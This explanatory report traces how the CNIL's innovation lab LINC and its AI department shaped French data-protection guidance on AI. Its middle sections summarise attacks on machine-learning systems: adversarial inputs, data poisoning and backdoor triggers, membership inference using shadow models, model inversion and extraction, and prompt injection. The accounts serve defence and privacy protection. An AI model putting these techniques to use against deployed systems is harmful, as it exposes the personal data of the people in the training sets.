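# How the CNIL's innovation lab, LINC, shaped its AI department and AI guidance

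## LINC, the AI department and Félicien Vallet

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. Since 2016 it has run an innovation laboratory, the Laboratoire d'innovation numérique de la CNIL (LINC), which studies and publishes on new digital technologies. In January 2023 it added an artificial intelligence (AI) department, the service de l'intelligence artificielle. Félicien Vallet, a computer scientist who was already writing for LINC in 2018, heads the department. The CNIL published an action plan on AI in May 2023 and later issued recommendations, known as how-to sheets, on developing AI systems within data protection law. Judging how much of this guidance came out of LINC's research first requires knowing how the CNIL is organised, because LINC and the AI department share a directorate and a website, and it is easy to credit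 the laboratory with the department's work.

### What the CNIL can order and what it can recommend

A law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL as an independent authority to protect personal data in public and private files and computer systems. Since 25 May 2018 it has applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that gives people rights over data about them and makes organisations answerable for how they use it. The CNIL had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

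A panel of the CNIL's members can make binding decisions, such as fining an organisation or ordering it to change its practices. In 2025 the CNIL issued 83 sanctions, with fines totalling about €487 million. Its guidelines, recommendations and how-to sheets are "soft law". They set out how the CNIL interprets the GDPR, and a company can take a different approach as long as it still complies with the GDPR.

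The CNIL's 18 members, most of them senior judges, parliamentarians or appointed experts, examine soft-law texts in plenary session, so the staff do not have the last word on guidance. The annual report lists Claude Castelluccia, a research director at Inria, the national computer science institute, as the member responsible for AI. Technical knowledge can therefore reach the guidance without going through LINC.

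### LINC as a team and as a website

LINC was created in 2016 to support innovation, according to Vallet's October 2024 slide presentation, *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données* (Vallet, 2024). The CNIL's foresight work predates the LINC name. A timeline for the site's tenth anniversary dates the first *cahier innovation et prospective*, a long foresight report, to 2012 and the launch of the LINC website to 2016 (CNIL, 2026). Early subjects included cookies, blockchain and connected vehicles. LINC published articles on voice assistants in 2018 and 2019, and a ChatGPT dossier and long-form pieces on AI in 2023 and 2024. The CNIL (2026) counts more than 300 articles and ten foresight reports in all.

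LINC is a department with a head and a small staff. The CNIL's *Le LINC* (2026), the laboratory's own presentation page, sets out four missions:

- **Explore:** anticipate how new technologies and their uses will affect privacy and civil liberties.
- **Exchange:** build links with companies, public institutions, researchers and civil society, and collect their views.
- **Equip:** develop tools for the public and for the CNIL's other departments.
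- **Experiment:** run projects to understand emerging digital practices.

MyData's *Regis Chatellier*, a conference biography of one of LINC's foresight officers, gives an older description of LINC with only three missions: exploring, experimenting and creating links. It lacks "equip", the mission in the current list that names the CNIL's own departments as users of LINC's work. Neither version includes writing guidance for companies, so if LINC shaped the how-to sheets, it did so by supplying material to colleagues rather than by drafting the sheets itself.

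The team is also less technical than the word "laboratory" may suggest. As of July 2026, the CNIL lists six people: a sociologist, an interaction designer, two foresight officers, a research and development engineer, and the head, Vincent Toubiana. Toubiana has a doctorate in computer science and joined the CNIL in 2013 as an engineer in the neighbouring technology expertise department. He has led LINC since 2021. Romain Pialat, the research and development engineer, arrived in late 2022, and only his profile lists AI as a main area of work.

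Departments other than LINC often write the technical articles on AI that appear on its site. In a retrospective of LINC's activity in 2024 and 2025, the CNIL credits the site's long-read files to the technology expertise and AI departments. Those files cover AI and elections, human control over automated decisions, cryptography, and cameras designed to capture less about the people they film. This is consistent with Vallet's 2024 slides, where he lists "articles LINC" among the ways his department talks to specialists.

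An article published by LINC may therefore have no author from the LINC team. When a CNIL guidance text cites the LINC website, the AI department may be citing its own staff. Such a citation still shows that research fed into guidance, but it is weak evidence that the lab influenced the department. The only way to tell whether an article came from the lab or the department is to check the byline and the post its author held at the time.

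### The AI department

The CNIL (2023) announced the AI department on 26 January 2023. The department would have five staff, including lawyers and specialised engineers, and would be part of what was then the Technology and Innovation Directorate, which already housed LINC. Its missions were to improve the understanding of AI systems inside and outside the CNIL, strengthen the CNIL's expertise on their privacy risks, prepare for the EU's AI Act (then under negotiation), and build relations with universities and companies.

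The announcement also divided the work between departments. The AI department would work on guidelines and recommendations with the directorate in charge of legal advice, then headed by Thomas Dautieu, and run experimental projects "in connection with the LINC". It would also help colleagues investigate complaints about AI systems and contribute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree common positions. The CNIL did not describe LINC as a source of guidance, although nothing in this arrangement stopped an experiment from informing a later recommendation.

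The CNIL's stated reasons for creating the department were mostly external. AI was advancing quickly, it raised privacy risks because it relies on large amounts of data, often personal, and the AI Act was coming. The CNIL also cited a study of 30 August 2022 by the Council of State, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. The Council had recommended giving the CNIL more resources and making it a national supervisory authority for AI systems.

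The CNIL also presented the department as a way to structure work under way since 2017. That year it organised a public debate on algorithms and AI, which led to a report on the ethical issues. It later dealt with AI in cases such as "augmented" cameras in public spaces and the tax authority's fraud-targeting project. In April 2022 it opened a web section on AI with a self-assessment guide, alongside more technical material on LINC's site about the security of AI systems. In the CNIL's account, LINC is one contributor among several. I would not read much into its small role there, because an announcement of this kind is partly a case for new powers and money, and explaining where the ideas came from would have served little purpose in it.

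The same announcement opened a programme of work on training databases, which led to the how-to sheets. When the CNIL presented the first sheets in a webinar in April 2024, its choice of speakers reflected the division of labour. Leautier, an engineer from the AI department, and Artola, a lawyer from the economic affairs department, gave the presentation, *Intelligence artificielle* (2024).

The department has grown only slightly since. In her foreword to the annual report of May 2026, the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, says it has six people and will need reinforcement. One CNIL job advert gives a figure of seven, including the head, and another, *Ingénieure / ingénieur IA au service de l’intelligence artificielle*, gives eight. The difference may come from vacant posts or from the date of the count. By any of these counts, fewer than ten people are expected to cover guidance, complaints,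 audits and the AI Act.

Both adverts also describe a reporting line that is missing from the organisation chart. The chart that the CNIL (2025) published in English places the AI department in the old directorate, now renamed the Directorate for Technologies, Innovation and Artificial Intelligence, with LINC, the technology expertise department and a small economic analysis unit. According to the adverts, however, the department answers jointly to the director of technology and the director of legal support. In 2023 the CNIL had spoken only of close collaboration with the lawyers, whereas the adverts make that tie formal. LINC has no equivalent authority over the AI department, though the two teams share a director.

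Bertrand Pailhès was that director when the CNIL created its AI department and issued its action plan and first how-to sheets. He had coordinated France's national AI strategy from July 2018 and came to the CNIL in November 2019, according to IAPP's *Bertrand Pailhés*. Michel Combot succeeded him on 1 October 2024, as the CNIL announced. Pailhès was as well placed as Vallet to carry priorities from the laboratory to the new department, though no document shows that he did.

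### Vallet's path to the department

Vallet graduated in engineering from Télécom Paris in 2007 and earned a doctorate in computer science there in 2011. According to the OECD's *Félicien Vallet*, he then worked as a researcher at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), the national audiovisual archive, on speech processing and on automatically extracting information from multimedia content. The biography does not give the date he joined the CNIL or any earlier job title there.

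Vallet was publishing on the LINC website by the middle of 2018. The CNIL's author page for him, *Félicien Vallet*, lists an interview of 4 June 2018 with Paul Francis, a researcher on anonymisation, about how to protect people in a dataset while keeping the statistics useful. In interviews over the following months, Juan Carlos Zuniga and Mathieu Cunche discussed privacy in technical standards, Chloé Clavel discussed the ability of machines to interpret emotions, and Glen Weyl of Microsoft discussed the collective exercise of data rights. Only Clavel's subject is plainly about AI. Vallet was covering privacy technology in general for LINC in 2018, and he concentrated on AI later.

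Speech was also the subject of his largest early project, a white paper on voice assistants that the CNIL presented in September 2020 and issued in English that November. The imprint lists Martin Biéri and Vallet as its "editors", with help from several colleagues, and Pailhès as editor-in-chief. *On the record* (Biéri and Vallet, 2020) examines three cases under the GDPR: using an assistant's basic functions, using a banking application by voice, and re-using the data an assistant collects to improve the service. It also gives separate advice to designers, application developers, integrators, organisations that install assistants, and users.

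The case about re-using data concerns what a company may do with data it already holds to improve its product, a problem the CNIL would meet again with AI training. According to the CNIL's *On the record* (2020), the notice that accompanied the English version, the white paper draws on work LINC had done since 2016. It is thus a clear early example of LINC research becoming practical advice under the CNIL's name, and Vallet was one of the two people responsible for the text.

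It is harder to establish whether Vallet belonged to LINC at the time. One source, *French DPA (CNIL) published its White Paper*, a short 2020 report on AI-Regulation.com signed MEB, describes Vallet and Biéri as "both engineers for LINC". "Engineer" is imprecise for at least Biéri, who joined LINC in 2019 but trained in health geography and competitive intelligence and works as a foresight officer. Someone who saw the two men present LINC's work could easily have assumed that both were on its staff.

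Vallet's official biographies don't show whether he was ever a member of LINC. They call him "a regular contributor to the LINC", which sounds like a description of an outsider, but they describe him in the present tense, as head of the AI department. Someone in that post would be a contributor today whether or not he had once been a member. The OECD's text, Polytechnique Insights' *Félicien Vallet* and IAPP's *Félicien Vallet* use the phrase in nearly identical sentences, so they probably share a single source and count as one piece of evidence.

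LINC's own page does not show whether Vallet worked there either. He is not listed among its current or former members, but the list of former members has only one name and is almost certainly incomplete, since the lab is ten years old. He may have worked in the technology expertise department, whose staff also write for the site, but no available document confirms this. His post before 2023 remains unknown, and the natural assumption that he was a LINC researcher promoted to run the AI department is unproven. It is safer to say that he had published on LINC's site for more than four years, and had co-written a major paper based on the lab's work, before the AI department existed.

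The documents do not show when Vallet became head of the AI department. The January 2023 announcement names Pailhès and Dautieu but no head for the new department. The earliest dated text to give Vallet the title appears to be his *Is it possible to regulate AI?* (*Polytechnique Insights*, 20 September 2023). He may have led the department from its first day.

Vallet was certainly speaking for the CNIL on AI by 5 June 2023, when he gave a talk on generative AI at a seminar on AI and finance. His slides, *IA génératives* (2023), give no job title for him, only the address of the CNIL's AI mailbox. He referred his audience to articles on the LINC website for two technical points, attacks that extract personal data from a model and ways to make a trained model forget data.

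## What LINC published on AI security and training data

The CNIL's how-to sheets cite LINC articles on extracting personal data from a trained model and on removing data from one (machine unlearning), the two technical points in Vallet's June 2023 slides. The sheets also cite LINC articles on federated learning, which trains one model on datasets that stay with their holders, and on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. Only the article on machine unlearning is more recent than the AI department.

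### The security dossier of 2022

LINC's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA*, a 40-page dossier dated April 2022, is the longest of these publications. Its three articles classify attacks on AI systems, set out a method of risk analysis and recommend protective measures. The English web version of the third article is dated 21 January 2022, so LINC may have put the articles online before collecting them in the dossier.

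Vallet wrote the dossier and signed it for the CNIL rather than LINC, as "responsable IA (CNIL)", roughly "AI lead". This suggests that he was already in charge of AI at the CNIL nine months before the department was announced. The byline is better evidence of his earlier post than his official biographies, because the CNIL is less likely to have updated a dated PDF than a web profile.

In the dossier, Vallet summarises published research for people who have to protect a system, without reporting new experiments, and he names his main sources. He points to ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques and case studies run by the American non-profit MITRE, and cites a list of good practices by the consulting firm Wavestone. His step-by-step account of one privacy attack follows an engineering blog post by Bianchi and Jublanc.

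His evidence on how often attacks happen is weaker. It includes a 2019 forecast from the research firm Gartner and figures from Adversa, an AI security start-up with an interest in the threat looking large. The dossier also cites a survey by Shankar and colleagues in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their AI systems, but that measures preparedness and is little evidence of how often they were attacked.

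### Three families of attack

LINC's dossier sorts attacks into three families (manipulation, infection and exfiltration) based on the attacker's aim and whether the attack takes place during training or once the system is in use.

In a manipulation attack, someone feeds a finished system an input designed to produce a wrong output. The change to the input can be too small for a person to notice. Eykholt and colleagues altered a Stop sign with marks that looked like graffiti, and a classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. Vallet also cites the CNIL's white paper on voice assistants, which had described commands hidden inside other sounds. An input built to fool one model often fools another that does the same task, so keeping a model secret protects it only in part.

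Infection attacks tamper with the training data or with the model itself. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with abusive tweets, and in less than ten hours it was posting extremist messages. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model works normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a classifier for American road signs and retrained the model on Swedish ones. The trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. This matters because most companies adapt existing models instead of building their own.

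Exfiltration attacks take information out of a system, and they bear most directly on privacy because that information may be personal data. The people it describes may never have used the system. Manipulation and infection can hurt people too, as the Stop sign shows, but the harm comes from a bad output rather than from disclosure. The dossier covers three kinds of exfiltration:

- **Membership inference:** testing whether a given record was in the training data.
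- **Model inversion:** reconstructing training data from the model.
- **Model extraction:** copying the model itself. This is mostly a threat to trade secrets, although some types of model store raw training records among their parameters.

The dossier predates ChatGPT, and its list of attacks leaves out some newer ones. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, still includes evasion, poisoning and model extraction. It adds prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will process. The dossier's three families of attack have aged better than the list of attacks within them, since prompt injection would fit under manipulation because the attacker works through the input.

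### Membership inference and memorisation

Membership inference works because a model is usually more confident about records it was trained on than about new ones. Suppose a hospital has trained a model to predict diagnoses, and an attacker can see how confident the model is in each answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Records | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Five patients in the training data | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.78 |
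| Five patients outside it | 0.93, 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 |

If the attacker guesses that every record scoring 0.90 or more was in the training data, the guess is right for eight patients out of ten, compared with about five for a coin toss. The result is still a probability, and it can mislead when few of the people tested are in the training data. If 100 out of 10,000 people were in it and the error rates stayed the same, the rule would flag 80 of the 100, but also 1,980 of the other 9,900. Only about 4% of the people flagged would be in the training data. A stricter cut-off of 0.95 would catch fewer patients in the table but wrongly flag none.

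The attacker can choose a cut-off without the hospital's data. LINC's dossier explains a method that Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017, in which the attacker gathers similar data and trains a substitute, or "shadow", model on half of it. The attacker knows which records trained the shadow model, so they can use its outputs to train a second model to distinguish records that were in the training data from those that were not. The attacker then applies the second model to the outputs of the hospital's model.

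Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. Vallet gives the example of a study in which a system sets the difficulty of a game for people with Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record helped train the system also learns the person's diagnosis, without seeing the record.

Memorisation exposes more, because the model reproduces the training data itself. The dossier reports that Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card and social security numbers from a language model, and that Wallace and colleagues found long passages copied from a training document in at least 0.1% of the texts that GPT-2 generated. Vallet discusses this under model inversion, which he treats as another name for data extraction. I think the two are worth separating, because inversion often yields something like an average of a category, such as a blurred face. It may be debatable whether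 that identifies anyone, but this is much less debatable for a card number copied exactly.

In 2022 Vallet wrote that experts still saw attacks on AI systems as fairly theoretical and hard to carry out. The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) reports a similar view among respondents to a later consultation, who called membership inference and related attacks difficult and costly in practice, but easier when a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. The CNIL had addressed the consultation to groups including AI providers and users, both of which gain if regulators consider the risk small.

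### Analysing the risk

The second article in LINC's dossier draws least on outside sources. The CNIL's existing method for privacy impact assessments rates each risk by its severity and likelihood. The dossier applies this method to machine learning through five questions.

| Question | What the answer covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The attacker | A competitor, a dissatisfied user, a state-funded group |
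| How? | Timing, knowledge, constraints and easier alternatives | An outsider who sees only the outputs |
| Why? | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Getting malware past an antivirus program |
| On what? | The kind of personal data at stake | Contact details, location, health, criminal convictions |
| With what effects? | Harm to people, from negligible to maximum | Financial loss, distress |

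The severity of a risk depends on the harm to people, and its likelihood depends on the attacker's means and the system's weaknesses. The same technique can therefore pose very different risks in different systems. Vallet writes that membership inference against a model for a serious disease could cause real distress, whereas disabling a system that reads emotions from faces might do limited harm. He also tells organisations to count data that a system infers about people, such as a probable illness, along with the data they collected.

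The "how" question also covers conventional attacks, because an AI system is still a computer system and attackers go for its weakest part. Someone who wants personal data may find it simpler to break into a database than to build shadow models.

### The recommended protections

The third article, published in English as *AI System Security* (Vallet, 2022), covers a system from design to operation. It advises developers to separate research and development from production. During development they often need more data than the finished system will use, because they do not yet know which data will help. Once they have chosen a model, they can cut the data down to what it needs. Under data protection law, the two phases may have different purposes and so different legal bases. The phases are harder to separate when a system keeps learning from new data while in use.

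A developer can make membership inference harder by limiting the number of queries or by returning answers without confidence scores. Without those scores, the attacker in the hospital example would have nothing to compare. Vallet also suggests replacing exact scores with low, medium or high, but if "high" began at 0.90, the attacker could still use the same cut-off as before.

Another option is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that no single person's record changes the result by much. More noise gives more protection but makes the model less useful. Differential privacy also does not guarantee protection in practice. The dossier's first article cites a successful membership attack on aggregated taxi and metro data protected this way.

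Vallet also mentions homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. According to the CNIL's how-to sheet on security, *Ensuring the security of an AI system’s development* (2026), training neural networks on encrypted data is still a subject of research.

The list of protections includes pruning and quantisation, which shrink a model by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Vallet explains how they save memory and computing time, but not how they would stop an attacker. He is clearer about the limits of the methods for countering corrupted data, none of which has a formal guarantee.

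### Federated learning

For designs that protect privacy from the start, LINC's dossier refers readers to an article on federated learning on the same site, *Chacun chez soi et les données seront bien gardées : l'apprentissage fédéré*. The dossier gives neither author nor date, but the link shows that the article existed by April 2022. Vallet claims that federated learning can sometimes protect data better than a centralised system because less data circulates.

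In the usual form of federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends the average back for another round. For two hospitals A and B, with n records each and a local parameter w, the new shared parameter is:

w = (n_A × w_A + n_B × w_B) / (n_A + n_B)

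In an invented example, hospital A has 9,000 records and a local value of 0.40, and hospital B has 1,000 records and a local value of 0.90. The shared value is (9,000 × 0.40 + 1,000 × 0.90) / 10,000 = 0.45. A simple average would give 0.65 because it counts both hospitals equally. Training a real model repeats this calculation for every parameter, over many rounds.

No patient record leaves either hospital, but the parameters still carry information about the patients. Hospital A knows its own value and the shared average. With only one other participant, it can calculate that B's value was 0.90 if it also knows how many records each hospital has. It could then run a membership inference attack on B's model. In the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection*, the researcher Aurélien Bellet calls federated learning part of the solution but "often not enough" to guarantee confidentiality.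 His team works with hospitals on federated learning and with the CNIL on data protection, so the CNIL also has access to this expertise outside LINC.

### Synthetic data

Alexis Léautier wrote LINC's two-part article on synthetic data in 2022. According to the CNIL's security sheet, it covers the techniques for producing synthetic data, their advantages and their limitations. Léautier later presented the first how-to sheets for the AI department, so he links the research on this subject to the guidance. LINC's author page lists him only as an "expert engineer", without a department. The page dates the second part to 17 August 2022 and the first to 18 October, so at least one of the dates is probably when a part was updated.

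Developers make synthetic data by fitting a model to real records and using it to generate artificial records with similar statistical patterns. For example, a hospital could share a table of invented patients whose age and blood pressure are related much as they are among its real patients. No row is meant to describe a real person.

A generator of synthetic data is itself a model trained on personal data, so it can memorise records and reproduce them. Membership inference can also work against it. LINC's dossier cites Hayes and colleagues, who in 2018 tested whether a particular face had been used to train a generator of synthetic images. In medical data, unusual patients are a particular problem because the generator must either imitate them closely or lose the information.

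*Synthetic Data*, subtitled "Anonymisation Groundhog Day" and posted on a researcher's website, concludes that synthetic data rarely gives more privacy than traditional methods while losing less usefulness, and that users cannot predict which patterns in the original data it will preserve. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adds that synthetic data may repeat the biases of the original, and that correcting them can make the data inaccurate.

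By 2026 the CNIL's security sheet suggested fictitious or synthetic records for a fairly narrow set of tasks that do not need real ones, such as security testing, software integration and some audits. Synthetic data can lose patterns found in real records, but this matters less for those tasks than for medical research.

### Machine unlearning

LINC published *Understand machine unlearning: anatomy of a goldfish* on 26 May 2023. LINC's index of AI articles lists no author, so the article cannot be credited to the laboratory or the department. Vallet had introduced the subject a year earlier in the security dossier, where he presented unlearning as a way for people to exercise their GDPR right to object after a model has learned from their data.

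Lahlouh and Jewison explain in *Le désapprentissage machine* (2025) that deleting a record from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Suppose a company's "model" is simply the average of four salaries, 20, 30, 40 and 110 thousand euros, which is 50. If the company deletes the highest salary from its table, the stored average is still 50 until someone recalculates it as 30. The company can subtract one person's contribution exactly from an average, but a neural network has no separate contribution to subtract because each training step depends on all the earlier ones.

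Retraining the model without the record is the sure remedy, but Lahlouh and Jewison point out that this is expensive. It is still the standard for judging cheaper methods. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, defines the goal of unlearning as a model that is equivalent to, or at least behaves like, one retrained without the data.

The dossier names one method, SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With ten equal parts, deleting one record means retraining one model on a tenth of the data. Saving each model at intermediate stages reduces the work further, because retraining can start from the last version trained without the record. However, each model learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. The developer must also choose this design before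 training begins, so SISA cannot help with a large model that already exists.

Other methods adjust the parameters of a finished model to approximate what retraining would have produced. They need less computation, but it is harder to prove that the data no longer influences the model. For generative models, developers also apply the term "unlearning" to measures that block certain outputs. These may stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address while leaving the address in the model.

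Removal can also create new privacy problems. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine unlearning and the EU's AI Act, describes two. Removing some records can expose information about people whose data remains, which researchers call the "onion effect". Removing a record too thoroughly can reveal that the model was trained on it. In the hospital example, patients outside the training data scored between 0.66 and 0.93. If the model's confidence in one patient fell to 0.20 after a deletion request, that unusually low score would suggest that the hospital had used the patient's record.

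## The 2023 action plan and the research done under it

The CNIL published its AI action plan on 16 May 2023, less than four months after announcing the AI department. LINC appears in only one of the plan's four parts. But LINC had already published a dossier on generative AI, and much of the research that followed appeared on its website.

### What prompted the plan

ChatGPT was the immediate reason for the plan. In the plan's text, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the CNIL presents it as a response to recent news about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, from processing Italian users' data. Complaints in France followed, according to Vallet's June 2023 slides. *Intelligence artificielle générative et création de contenu informationnel* recounts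 that one came from the MP Éric Bothorel, who accused ChatGPT of spreading incorrect information about him. By the time of the plan, the CNIL had received several complaints and opened an investigation.

Many AI developers had also told the CNIL they were unsure how the GDPR applied to AI, especially to training generative models. The CNIL (2024) gave much the same reason a year later when it issued its first how-to sheets. The AI Act was adding pressure as it moved forward. The European Parliament had adopted a compromise position on it only days before the plan, according to *French CNIL released an action plan for AI focusing on generative AI*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. None of this pressure came from LINC, so any influence the lab had would have been on the plan's content.

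### The four parts

The first part, "understand", sets out six subjects:

- the fairness and transparency of data processing
- scraping, the automated collection of data from websites
- the protection of what users type into AI tools
- people's rights over their data
- bias and discrimination
- security

The CNIL makes these six subjects a priority for both the AI department and LINC, without dividing the work between them. It then points to LINC's new dossier as a way to highlight issues specific to generative AI. LINC's website had already covered all six, with security in Vallet's 2022 dossier and the others in the new one.

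Under "guide", the CNIL promised a consultation on a guide to sharing and re-using data, including data freely available online. It also promised publications on building training databases, starting in the summer of 2023. Their topics would include the rules for scientific research, how long developers may keep training data, and who is responsible when one company builds a database, another trains a model on it and a third uses the model.

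The support part mostly extended existing programmes. The CNIL's sandbox, which gives selected projects tailored advice, had taken on 12 health projects in 2021 and 10 education projects in 2022. The 2023 call would include AI in the public sector. The CNIL also offered help to suppliers of "augmented" cameras for the 2024 Olympics and to innovative companies, the first of which worked on AI.

Under "audit", the CNIL said it needed a tool to examine AI systems submitted to it. Its 2023 inspections would focus on augmented cameras, the use of AI against fraud, and complaints, including those about OpenAI. It would check whether organisations had assessed the risks to people, informed them and given them a way to exercise their rights.

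The CNIL mentions neither LINC nor the AI department in the last three parts of the plan, so LINC's absence from them is not strong evidence that its role was small. In the introduction, however, the CNIL describes the department as dedicated to AI and responsible for supporting the rest of the organisation, while giving LINC no such general role.

### The dossier on generative AI

LINC dates the four-part dossier to 26 April 2023, although some of its experiments were published earlier that month. The English versions of the first three parts are now dated 10 March 2025. The legal article describes an event of 28 April 2023, so someone revised it after publication. It still presents the AI Act as a draft and the CNIL's 2023 work as upcoming, so most of the text probably predates the plan.

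The first part, LINC's unsigned *ChatGPT* (2025), explains that a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The model then relates the words in a sentence by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In an invented example, "it" is (2, 1), "animal" is (3, 1) and "road" is (1, 0). "It" and "animal" score 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, while "it" and "road" score 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the model ties "it" more closely to "animal". A real model's lists have hundreds of entries or more. After many such steps, the model generates an answer one likely word at a time.

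The article is more useful on where the data came from. Much of the training text was scraped from the web. The 500 most visited domains in one of the main collections included 79 American academic sites but only one French university. OpenAI then had 40 people write example answers and used about 11,000 of them to adjust the model. It used some 30,000 rated answers to train a second model to recognise good responses. It also reused people's conversations with ChatGPT to improve the service. Personal data could therefore come from users' own messages as well as from web pages about people who might never have heard of OpenAI.

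In *What regulations should govern the design of generative AI ?*, Malroux (2025) argues that existing law already covers generative AI. Under a 2019 EU directive, developers may mine publicly accessible works for commercial purposes unless the authors object. The GDPR applies to personal data even when it is public. People have a right to know what data a company holds about them, but they have to ask the company rather than ChatGPT, which will only predict plausible text to go with a name.

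Malroux leaves two harder questions open: whether a developer's safeguards can justify scraping personal data without consent, and how people can exercise their rights over a model that has already learned from their data. The Italian case shows the difficulty. To get ChatGPT back online in Italy, OpenAI let users and non-users object to the processing of their data and offered to delete inaccurate information, but correcting that information appeared technically impossible.

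Malroux was a lawyer in the CNIL's economic affairs department, where one of the presenters of the first how-to sheets also worked. The dossier's legal analysis therefore came from outside LINC, although the CNIL's plan credits the dossier to the lab.

LINC staff wrote the other two parts. *From training to practice* (Biéri, 2025) moves from how models are trained to how people use them. According to the CNIL's summary in the plan, it covers the reliability of information, malicious uses, and ways of detecting generated content and warning the public about it. LINC returned to detection in October 2023 with an article on the available tools and another on digital watermarks, which mark content so that people can identify its origin.

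### LINC's experiments

*The laibours of Hercules* (2023) introduces three experiments that Guillaumot, LINC's designer, and Pialat, its research engineer, carried out between December 2022 and February 2023. LINC was therefore already testing generative AI when the CNIL announced the AI department.

In the most elaborate experiment, described in *Lock, Stock and Two Smoking Bairrels*, Guillaumot and Pialat (2023) tried to invent a person. They asked ChatGPT for a fictional character and got Amelia, a 25-year-old biologist with dark brown hair and green eyes. They then turned the description into instructions for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose code is public. Making her look like the same person in every image took a lot of manual sorting, and they kept only 17 of more than 300 images.

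They then depicted Amelia in compromising situations, including as an arms trafficker and in pornographic images. The results had obvious flaws, such as guns that turned into cameras. A separate video of her as a child was also full of glitches, though they thought they could make it convincing with more time. When they tried to create other characters, the tools kept producing the same happy, healthy stereotypes.

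The other two experiments dealt with ChatGPT's reliability. *Caitch me if you can* (Guillaumot and Pialat, 2023) reports that when asked how to collect cow eggs, ChatGPT explained what to bring and where to find the nest. A later version answered that cows do not lay eggs. *Is there a (co-)pilot in the plane ?* (Guillaumot and Pialat, 2023) reports that ChatGPT did well on short pieces of code as a programming assistant, but could suggest software libraries that did not exist. The article also warns that developers who paste in their code may be giving OpenAI sensitive data.

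These were demonstrations with early tools and did not measure how often ChatGPT made mistakes. They could help colleagues and the public understand the technology, but they gave the CNIL little basis for a legal recommendation.

### How closely the dossier matches the plan

The dossier's legal and technical articles overlap with some of the topics the CNIL promised to address under "guide", but several have no counterpart.

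| Topic in the plan | In the dossier | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Re-use of data freely available online | Whether scraping is lawful without consent | Close |
| Rights of access, rectification and objection | How people can exercise them, including over a trained model | Close |
| Selection, accuracy and minimisation of training data | Unrepresentative web sources; data quality as a risk to assess | Partial |
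| Stating a purpose for general-purpose models | Only how the AI Act might classify such systems | Weak |
| Responsibilities of database builders, model developers and users | Malroux expressly leaves aside who answers for breaches | None |
| Rules for scientific research | Nothing | None |
| How long to keep training data | Nothing | None |

Copyright takes up a large part of Malroux's article, but the plan mentions intellectual property only when it describes LINC's dossier. The CNIL did not promise to work on the topic, as one would expect from a data protection authority. The article matches the "audit" part of the plan most closely, since Malroux discusses risk assessments, informing people and people's rights, the three things the CNIL said it would check.

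Even the close matches are weak evidence that the dossier shaped the plan, because a lawyer who had never read the dossier could have drawn up much the same list. All three checks are ordinary GDPR requirements. The Italian authority had just raised the lawfulness of training and people's rights in a case that every European regulator was following, and the CNIL had already consulted several organisations about training databases.

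Vallet's slides of 5 June 2023 are better evidence that the AI department used the dossier. To illustrate ChatGPT's training data, Vallet names the same eleven websites as the dossier's first article, in the same order, from Reddit and BlogSpot to *Le Figaro* and *Ouest-France*. His account of the Italian case also gives OpenAI's main concessions in the same order as Malroux does, including the remark that correction appeared impossible.

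The overlap could also mean that Vallet's staff had helped write the unsigned article. The material he repeats comes from that article and from Malroux, and the slides show no sign of the experiments by LINC's own team. He also suggested, as an idea still under consideration, that a chatbot could filter its answers without any change to the model, much as search engines sometimes have to remove results about a person.

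### The AI department on LINC's site

In his October 2024 slides, Vallet lists the LINC articles his department uses to communicate with specialists under "understand", along with following new technology, teaching CNIL staff about AI and informing the public. He lists practical guides, training for professionals and the consultation on developing AI systems under "guide", where he does not mention LINC.

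Two of the series that the CNIL credits to its AI and technology expertise departments came out that year, one on elections in July and one on human control over automated decisions in October. The October series covers people's tendency to trust or doubt a machine's advice too much, and the problem of systems that make predictions without explaining them. The two departments supplied the research for both series, and LINC provided the place to publish it.

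It is less clear who wrote that month's two-part article on the security of large language models, because LINC's index gives only the titles, dates and opening lines. The article continues the subject of Vallet's 2022 dossier, so the AI department is a likely source.

### The explainability study

On its site, LINC announced a project on explainable AI on 31 July 2024. Researchers in this field look for ways to show why a system produced a particular result, which is difficult with neural networks because nobody writes their rules by hand. The CNIL (2025) describes a study that combines mathematical analysis of explainability techniques with quantitative and qualitative social science. The CNIL's partners in the study are researchers from the Paris university Sciences Po and the Center for Research in Economics and Statistics (CREST).

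LINC published three articles on explainability on 8 July 2025. They introduce the problem, review the main methods and give a sociologist's view of explainability research. Two weeks later the CNIL was still promising to publish initial findings "soon" on LINC's site. The articles may have been groundwork for those findings, or they may be the findings themselves, if the CNIL drafted its announcement before they came out.

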